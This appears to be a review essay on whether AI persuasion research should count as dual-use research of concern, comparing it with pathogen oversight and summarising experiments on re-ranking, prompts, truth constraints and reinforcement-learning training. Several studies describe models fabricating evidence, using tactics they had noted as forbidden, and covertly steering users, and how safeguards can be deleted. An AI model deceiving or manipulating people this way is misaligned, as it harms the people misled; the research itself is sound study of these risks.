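Grinbaum and Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, propose classifying research on powerful generative AI as DURC. They would not include everything that can be used for harm. They note that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. One criterion they suggest is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. Because it includes negligence, this criterion is broader than the definition in *Thorny Roses*, which covers only malicious reuse. A clinic's chatbot that exaggerates could meet it if enough patients used the chatbot.

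They then rewrite NSABB's seven categories for language models. The table below lists five of them, with an added column that applies each to a dialogue method.

| Category in biology | Version in Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Possible example among dialogue methods |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Highly persuasive disinformation, deepfakes, stronger cyberattacks | Choosing replies by predicted change of opinion |
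| Disrupts immunity or vaccination | Models that outpace watermarks and fact-checking | Marking down replies that a detector flags |
| Increases stability or spread | Text or code that disguises malicious intent, produced faster than people can check it | Friendly small talk that carries a scam past safety filters |
| Alters the range of hosts | Lower costs, which let more people attack | A prompt that an unskilled scammer can copy |
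| Makes hosts more susceptible | Growing dependence on AI content and less trust in other sources | A companion chatbot that wins a user's trust before selling something |

Some of these parallels are loose. In biology, the range of hosts determines who can become a victim, but its counterpart in the rewritten list determines who can become an attacker. A bigger problem is that nearly any capable language model fits all seven categories. The Fink committee wanted to pick out a few experiments from a large field, but the rewritten list covers most of the field and gives a reviewer no way to choose among papers. The categories are more useful when applied to single methods. Re-ranking for persuasion clearly meets the first, while nucleus sampling meets none of them clearly, though it could raise a question about detection.

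Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want a ban, and they value the DURC label partly as a political signal. They also want the label to spread responsibility among researchers, the programmers who design safety layers, the companies that deploy a model, the platforms that host it, regulators and users. They think researchers should not be liable for everything a system might later do, and they compare this limited responsibility to that of parents for their children.

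The comparison suits a model better than a method, because a model's makers train it and can go on correcting it, while the people who devise a method have no continuing control over what others build. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also leave open how large each party's share of the responsibility should be, and they call for criteria to settle this. Without such criteria, each party can claim that someone else in the chain is responsible.

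Bioethicists offer a more practical way to divide the work. They describe three stages at which different people can intervene: someone makes a dangerous discovery, a malicious person obtains it, and that person manages to use it. For a persuasion method, a funder could ask for an accuracy check before the research starts, a journal could question the release of a trained scorer, and a bank could delay a victim's payment. No single safeguard has to be reliable, because the others can still help if a detector fails or a rival paper appears.

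### Dangerous agents and an open-ended skill

A biosafety committee can ask whether an experiment would change how a particular virus, a physical thing, spreads, and the answer does not depend on who is asking. Persuasion research has nothing comparable to list. A list of dangerous techniques would have to include everyday charity practices such as telling donors what their money achieves.

Defining the danger by outcome, as the 2026 policy does, looks more promising, but persuasion research would need a different kind of outcome. The public may benefit from knowing that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals, but hardly anyone wants to use the altered virus, whereas a health service does want to use a more persuasive chatbot. Greater transmissibility can therefore be a warning sign in itself, but greater persuasiveness is often the intended benefit. Reviewers of a persuasion method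 would do better to ask what is lost in exchange for persuasiveness, for instance whether the method rewards false claims as readily as true ones.

They would also need to decide how likely a harm has to be before it counts. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think that NSABB's recommendations had little lasting effect on science partly because their wording asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". The 2026 policy sets a clearer threshold. A project has the potential for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That test would work well for dialogue research. Experts could reasonably expect fraudsters to use a scorer trained on successful sales conversations, but not a method for avoiding repeated words.

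### DNA suppliers and copyable code

Someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still has to make it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls DNA and RNA synthesis a "choke point" in protein engineering with AI. A designer usually has to order the genetic material from a company, which can check the order.

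The US government tightened those checks on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence) and report suspicious orders. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close this gap.

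A fraudster does not depend on a supplier the way a buyer of synthetic DNA does, because a fraudster who loses access to a company's model can switch to an open-weight one. Messaging platforms and banks are closer to a checkpoint, because the fraudster has to reach a victim and collect the money. But they have a harder time recognizing misuse than a DNA screener does, because the screener can compare an order with sequences linked to known pathogens and toxins, whereas the opening weeks of a romance scam consist of ordinary friendly messages.

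A persuasion paper is more immediately useful to an attacker than a virology paper, because the reader doesn't need a laboratory. But withholding it also achieves less, because anyone who works out the method independently can start using it at once. The need for a laboratory offers only limited protection in biology, too. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an earlier National Research Council report that described the materials for a biological attack as inexpensive and widely available.

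### Rare catastrophes and frequent small harms

*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that NSABB feared the H5N1 papers could help someone start a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. A danger that large can justify strict precautions even if it is very unlikely, partly because society might discover a mistake too late. Most harms from persuasive dialogue are individually smaller and do not spread from one victim to the next.

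Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a virology paper adds a one in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but there is a 99.9% chance that no such pandemic happens for a century, so a century without one would be little evidence about whether publication was wise. Now suppose that publishing a persuasion method leads to 1,000 extra frauds a year, each costing the victim £5,000. Victims lose £5 million a year, starting in the first year, and the authorities can respond.

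The case for banning a line of research outright is therefore weaker for persuasion, and the case for monitoring after release is stronger. Monitoring would still be difficult. Fraud statistics record losses but not the technique used, and a slow shift in political opinion has many possible causes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that DURC frameworks cover only the short or medium term and would miss the gradual influence of language models on a culture and its language. Gradual harm can also become large before anyone feels responsible for it.

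Experiments are easier to interpret in persuasion research than in virology. Virologists cannot test on people whether an altered virus spreads, so they rely on ferrets, and scientists disputed what the H5N1 studies had shown. Persuasion researchers can recruit consenting adults and measure how much their opinions or donations change. A journal could reasonably ask for a comparison with an ordinary prompt before deciding whether a method needs special handling. But that comparison would measure influence, which may be good or bad for the people influenced. Experts also still disagree about how to weigh benefits against risks in gain-of-function research, according to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who expect the same for language models because their benefits are hard to quantify.

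### Committees, funding and ordinary speech

Biology had oversight committees before the dual-use debate began, and the US genetic engineering rules they apply are nearly 50 years old. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes to replace those rules, describes biosafety committees, review boards for human research and committees for animal research as the three pillars of institutional oversight. In addition to these committees, the 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to set up a group of at least five qualified people to review potentially dangerous work.

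Persuasion research often passes through only one of these bodies, the board that protects human participants. The board can make sure that volunteers consent and that researchers don't deceive them without good reason. People later targeted by a scam that uses the method are not participants and have not consented. A university could ask the board to consider them too, but the board would need members with expertise in fraud and online platforms, much as biosafety committees need microbiologists.

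Biological oversight also depends heavily on government funding, which officials can withhold. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that governments lack this leverage over most large AI developers, which rely on private funding. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because the new US policies on pathogens and DNA orders also reach private laboratories only weakly, and some persuasion research is publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could set conditions for its own projects without a new law.

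The main difference between persuasion and pathogen research is that everyone practices persuasion. People need training and a secure laboratory to alter a flu virus, but they argue, advertise, campaign and console without asking permission. A board with the power to suppress effective techniques would therefore decide how well citizens may argue. Governments also have an interest in the outcome, since they run information campaigns and some spread propaganda. NSABB's members had no comparable interest in bird flu. These are good reasons to keep any review of persuasion methods advisory and independent of government, and to direct legal prohibitions at deception instead of persuasive power.

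The H5N1 episode suggests that advice can still have some effect. A board without legal power got two leading journals to hold back papers while people debated whether to publish them. The board's main handicap was that it gave its advice after the research was done. Persuasion researchers can avoid this problem by seeking advice when they design a study. They can then still add an accuracy check to a scorer, or decide not to record the conversations that others would need to train a similar scorer.

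### Tiered access for a persuasion method

The H5N1 plan to publish the findings but give the full methods only to authorised researchers was an early form of tiered access. More recent proposals apply the idea to AI tools and data. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* covers tools that could help people engineer dangerous pathogens. According to a summary in NTI's *AIxBio*, access should be stricter for riskier tools, and security should not come at the expense of fair access. A related proposal, Biosecurity Data Levels, would sort pathogen data into tiers.

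Researchers could divide a persuasion method in a similar way. Prompts and the idea of re-ranking spread too easily to be worth guarding, but an outsider would have to spend money and recruit thousands of people to replace the trained scorer and the conversations used to train it. The researchers could keep the scorer on a server and let only approved users query it. This would slow down a small fraud operation but not an organisation with its own conversation records.

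Deciding whom to approve would be harder than in biology. A virologist can point to a laboratory, a safety record and an employer, and most people agree on what counts as a legitimate reason to study a virus. For a persuasion scorer, it would be easy to approve platforms that want to detect manipulation and academics who want to check the results. But a respectable political party, advertising agency or health ministry might still use the scorer to mislead. Conditions on use would therefore matter more than credentials. The host could require users to filter out false claims before ranking replies, and log queries to check that they do.

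Controls can also delay people who need access quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection to Biosecurity Data Levels. Much of the early research on how mutations helped the coronavirus enter cells and evade antibodies might have fallen into restricted tiers while laboratories around the world were trying to use it. Controls on a persuasion scorer could cause similar delays in an epidemic. A vaccination campaign might need the scorer within days, and a month of checks would delay the campaign without stopping a well-funded group that had already trained its own to spread rumours about the vaccine.

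## Experiments on how much a method adds to persuasion

A capable model with an ordinary prompt can already change minds, so anyone assessing a published method needs to know how much more persuasive it makes the model. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this for several methods in their re-ranking experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. They recruited 42,357 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some took part more than once, so the three experiments produced 76,977 responses.

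Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that argued for it, then rated it again. The 707 positions leaned left and right in roughly equal numbers and covered subjects from immigration to housing costs. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, which took about nine minutes.

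A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the gap between the two groups' average final opinions, adjusting for where people had started. Without a control group, changes caused by answering the same question twice would look like persuasion. Suppose support rose from 50 to 61 after a conversation and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The conversation's effect would then be nine percentage points.

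To measure what a method added, the team randomly assigned people to versions of the same model with or without it. For two open Llama models, they tested re-ranking alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, both together and neither.

### What each method added

In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that re-ranking, in which a reward model selects the reply predicted to persuade the listener most, added 2.32 points to the 7.3 that the Llama models achieved without it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

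Commercial models gained much less from re-ranking. They gained nothing in one experiment and 0.80 points in the next, for an average gain of 0.63 points on top of an effect of 9.8. The value of the published method therefore depends on which model its user already has. A propagandist with a commercial model would increase that model's effect by about 6%, while one with only the small Llama model would increase its effect by about half.

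| Change | Added effect on opinions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Re-ranking, open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Re-ranking, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open Llama models | 0.26 (not reliable) |
| Information prompt instead of a basic one | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

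The small model's result has attracted attention because many people could run such a model on a laptop. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones. This description omits the reward model that chose the small model's replies, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service. Someone who wanted to run the whole system outside a company's control would also need an open-weight reward model. One might work just as well, but the experiments did not test this.

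However, the researchers think that 2.32 points understates what re-ranking can do, because their scorer chose only among replies that the model had written under the same prompt. A scorer that could also choose between a statistic and a story, for instance, would have more varied replies to pick from.

A short prompt instruction added about as much persuasion as the reward model. Models moved opinions by 8.34 points when instructed only to be as persuasive as possible (the basic prompt), and by 10.60 points when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than the basic prompt.

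Personalisation made little difference, despite widespread fears about personally tailored political messages. The team tried giving models a participant's opinion and reasons, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the scorer. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point.

The largest gain in the table came from a method that nobody outside OpenAI can copy. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, which the company has not described. OpenAI may not have intended to make the model more persuasive, but its customers got a more persuasive model. Restrictions on published methods would not have prevented this change. The change also reduced accuracy more than re-ranking did.

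### The cost in accuracy

The methods that worked mostly made models state more facts, or apparent facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that, across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Re-ranking also led the Llama models to make more claims, but only about one more per conversation.

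The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). It rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not.

The share of accurate claims fell when models became more persuasive. The March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% of the time otherwise. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the older version. Re-ranking lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.22 points, a loss that an honest user of the method, such as a health service, would probably not notice without checking.

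False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. When they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones did not predict persuasion either. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones. If so, a developer could improve accuracy without making the model much less persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning partly supports this, since it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

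Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best options. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training would be most persuasive, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Those conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, they moved opinions by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

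The team made this estimate by sorting conversations that had already taken place, not by building a system with every option switched on and testing it on new people. A determined campaign might be more persuasive than estimated if it chose methods that work well together, or less persuasive if people tired of reading so many facts.

### What remained a month later

The team contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 on one set of issues and from 8.99 to 3.75 on another. Thus 36% and 42% of the original effects remained, which is substantial for a nine-minute chat.

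Conversation's advantage over a written message mostly disappeared within a month. Some participants had read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message initially moved opinions by 6.05 points, compared with 8.80 for the conversation. A month later, the effects were 3.00 and 3.17 points. A campaign that cares about opinions on polling day might therefore gain little from using a chatbot instead of a leaflet, unless it can reach people shortly before they vote.

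The follow-up took place before the team had tested re-ranking, so nobody knows how long its own contribution lasts. If it faded at the same rate as the rest of the persuasive effect, the 2.32 points would shrink to less than one within a month.

### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of text

If an ordinary model with a good prompt can outperform skilled human persuaders, publishing the prompt gives its readers something they could not get by hiring those people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models can do better than such persuaders in the project that included the fundraising experiment. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with an AI model, a human persuader or a neutral control chatbot. In the three experiments on political opinions, the models used the information prompt from the earlier study.

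The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
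|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a single experiment, while those in the other rows pool three. Measured from a single experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which may have been chance.

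The coaching in effect tested how much a published prompt helps a person without a model. The debaters had the instructions and could see them applied, but they could not type fast enough to follow them as the AI did. Before coaching, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second.

The researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily so that its messages averaged roughly the debaters' length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of under two points. It made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood also fell, but by about half as much.

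The researchers changed speed and length together, so they cannot say which mattered more. The result still suggests that messaging platforms could reduce AI persuasion by limiting how much text an account sends and how quickly, whatever method the account uses. Such a limit would remove the AI's advantage over experts but would not make it harmless, because the slowed AI still matched debaters who included world champions, and its operator could run thousands of such conversations at once.

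The researchers also note that fact-heavy conversations are effective at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore gave the AI different instructions for the fundraising experiment, in which it increased average giving by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. A paper that identifies the best prompt for changing opinions may not be much help to a fraudster who wants a payment.

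The effects on opinions faded here too. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners therefore provided little protection against falsehood, so any protection has to come from the system that writes the messages. The next experiments tested whether a developer can build in that protection.

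### An instruction to be accurate

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers compared each person's belief before and after the conversation. They didn't use a control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something else.

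Standard GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it. A version with the safeguards removed did about the same, raising belief by 13.6 points and lowering it by 12.1. OpenAI's safeguards had little effect because the standard model was willing to promote conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations.

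The team then told standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Its effect when promoting a theory dropped to 4.55 points, while its effect when debunking one stayed at about 11. The share of plainly false claims in conversations that promoted a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o had to make the case without its strongest made-up claims, and its effect was only 64% as large as before.

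The remaining effect came largely from true statements used misleadingly. A model can list suspicious facts, leave out the innocent explanation and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under the new instruction, belief in the theory rose by about five points. An accuracy check on a re-ranker would have the same weakness. It could reject a reply that invented a statistic, but not one that quoted a real figure and omitted the figure that put it in context. To catch the second kind, a checker would have to judge whether the whole argument was fair, which is much harder to automate.

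In a final study, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. When it did promote theories, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's.

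Users can get around both safeguards. A paper can include the instruction in its published prompt, but anyone who copies the prompt can delete it. GPT-5.2's resistance is part of the model, so users can't delete it from the prompt, but they can paste the same prompt into Grok. The instruction is therefore most useful for people who mean well, such as a health service that copies a published prompt without thinking about accuracy, and does almost nothing to stop a propagandist.

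Corrections were surprisingly effective. After the first study, a second chatbot told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the first chatbot had misled them, and rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who had a transcript of every lie. A bank or fact-checker that suspects a stranger's chatbot has misled someone would usually have no transcript. Participants were more cautious in public than in private. Conversations that promoted a theory had much less effect on the posts they said they would share than debunking conversations did.

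### Training a model to persuade

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, which can make the model less likely to follow an instruction to be honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to act as prosecutors. The cases came from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The researchers could identify made-up claims by checking each argument against the list.

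After every round, the juror stated a probability of guilt. The training reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest about the evidence, but the training did not reward honesty.

After training, the prosecutors were much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% probability of guilt, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The number of claims they invented also rose more than fourfold, in one case from about one per trial to more than six. In the trial of two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, for example, the trained prosecutor cited nonexistent surveillance video from a pub.

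The models also invented facts in two settings they had not been trained on, one about selling houses and the other about nutrition. When the researchers asked whether a claim the models had invented was a true fact about the case, later versions more often said yes. Some of the false claims the juror heard were therefore probably errors rather than deliberate deceit.

When Wei and colleagues compared tactics, misrepresenting the evidence and telling the juror what to believe were associated with some of the largest shifts, but so was logical argument. The reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, so training strengthened whatever worked. Re-ranking does not distinguish them either, yet it made the Llama models only slightly less accurate. The studies used different measures, so the comparison is loose, but a likely reason is that a re-ranker can only choose among replies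 the model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model to write replies it previously produced rarely or never.

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy. The first was to teach the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable, using a prompt that listed 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics, sometimes with extra training on honest examples. The list alone reduced the number of forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Adding training on examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reduction to 45% in the smaller model. But the prosecutors soon returned to the forbidden tactics once persuasion training began. In some cases, a prosecutor noted in its written reasoning which tactics were forbidden, then used them in its argument anyway.

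The second remedy changed the reward. A judge model looked for the 11 forbidden tactics, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one that it used. Suppose a dishonest argument uses two of them and raises the juror's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, while an honest one raises it only to 0.5. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the rewards would be:

- dishonest argument: 0.9 − 0.1 − (2 × 0.3) = 0.2
- honest argument: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

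Without the penalty, the dishonest argument would have earned 0.8 and won easily. With it, both models used less than half as many forbidden tactics after 200 steps of training. Their persuasiveness rose by only 26% to 27%, whereas training without a penalty had raised it by about three quarters in one model and more than doubled it in the other. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's honest examples gave a better balance between avoiding forbidden tactics and being persuasive. Forbidden tactics fell by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger, and persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

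The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to conclude, more than it reduced distortions of the evidence. The figures may overstate its effect somewhat, because the same model imposed the penalties and judged the results, and a prosecutor could have learned to evade that particular model. However, the researchers compared the model's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 30 trials and found 95% agreement.

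The third remedy was to train the prosecutor to recognise fabrications. It became almost perfect at this but used nearly as many forbidden tactics as before. It was still rewarded for making claims it could recognise as false.

The penalty is the easiest of these remedies to publish with a training method, since it requires one extra term in a formula and a judge to apply it. It would help a clinic that followed the published method in good faith, but a propagandist could set the 0.3 to zero and get a more persuasive model. Deleting the accuracy instruction likewise makes a false case more convincing. Such safeguards can protect people from a careless user of the method but not from a malicious one.

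### Paid participants and simulated jurors

Experiments with people are more reliable for comparing methods than for predicting how much any method would achieve elsewhere. Participants were randomly assigned to versions of a model, so the gap in persuasiveness between re-ranked and ordinary replies is unlikely to reflect differences between participants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of messages on online volunteers tracked their effects on representative samples. They therefore trust the ranking of methods more than the absolute sizes of their effects.

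The effect sizes depend on conditions that a persuader outside a study would struggle to recreate. Participants had agreed to a conversation, were paid for their time and were mostly attentive. In the later experiments, a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. People who ignore political messages would not have signed up, and nobody was arguing the other side. All the persuaders were strangers, so it is also unclear how the results would carry over to conversations between people who know each other. The trust that romance scams depend on builds up over weeks, so it had no time to develop.

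Ethics also limits these experiments. Researchers could ask people to give away part of a £1 bonus, but they could not try to take someone's savings. Costello and colleagues had participants draft social media posts without publishing them, because the team did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Researchers therefore have the least direct evidence about the most harmful uses of a persuasion method.

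Simulated listeners avoid that difficulty, since a fabrication cannot hurt a simulated juror. A model can also practise on them thousands of times, which let Wei and colleagues show what a reward leads to under heavy training. But simulated listeners cannot show whether people would believe what the model learns to say. The researchers had told the juror that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that any evidence it revealed was "always true". A juror who accepts this has no reason to question surveillance video in a trial from before 1914, which a human juror would probably have found absurd.

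The fourfold rise in fabrication is therefore good evidence of what training on persuasion alone does to a model, but only weak evidence of how many people such a model would deceive. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated jurors may not respond as people do, and suggest building more realistic ones. They took their courtroom cases from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a project with that aim. More realistic simulated listeners would make safety tests more reliable, but they would also help anyone training a manipulative model. The project's impact statement warns that related techniques could help models manipulate vulnerable people, especially when their weaknesses are known, and recommends checking training environments for harmful exploitation.

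## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

Political campaigns, governments and criminals have had access to capable chatbots for several years. If the public responded to chatbots as paid volunteers do in experiments, some of the effects should be visible by now. In the autumn of 2026 several writers looked for those effects and found very little.

### The missing persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, began with the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Tadepalli reasoned that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans would have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a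 one-point advertising effect. The advertisements were also not interactive, so this result has little bearing on dialogue methods.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign used a chatbot to canvass voters by text, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that rate, 1,700 out of 100,000 voters would reply. If each of them moved by ten points, roughly the effect chatbots have in experiments, the average opinion of the 100,000 would move by 0.17 points. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns were trying to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

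Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate the two steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, calling the first "receive" and the second "accept". Simon cites their estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

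A campaign's total effect is the number of people who have the conversation multiplied by the average effect of each conversation. A published method that makes each conversation a third more persuasive, as re-ranking did for the open Llama models, would therefore make the total effect a third larger. But if hardly anyone has the conversation, the total effect would still be very small.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and notes that the fundraising study involved only fractions of a pound. However, one piece of field evidence suggests that AI can be highly persuasive outside the lab. Researchers from Zurich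 secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, whereas GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test with hired raters. The accounts also lied freely, posing for example as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor.

People came to that forum to be argued with, so the accounts did not have to win their attention. The result therefore fits Simon's argument, but it also suggests that ethical limits make laboratory chatbots less persuasive than chatbots run by a dishonest operator would be. The percentile reflects the combined effect of GPT-4o and its invented biographies, so it cannot be attributed to any one published method.

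### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured persuasion with and without enforced attention in the same experiment. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

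A control group kept the ordinary assistant. In the covert group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The remaining participants kept the ordinary assistant until the final survey, when a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

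Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. These are changes in the share of people who support the policy, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. On a finer index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

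The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the effects of covert arguments from August had weeks to fade. In the re-ranking study, more than half of a conversation's effect disappeared within a month. Velez and colleagues separately analysed people who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had conversations that offered an opening to bring up basic income. The covert effect in this group was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. They warn that this comparison is not strictly causal, since people's own behaviour determined whether they were in the group.

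The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the subject because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but only a third of the covert group had encountered it after five weeks. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered it. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Abortion and immigration would have offered fewer opportunities, since they came up in 0.04% and 0.3% of conversations, respectively.

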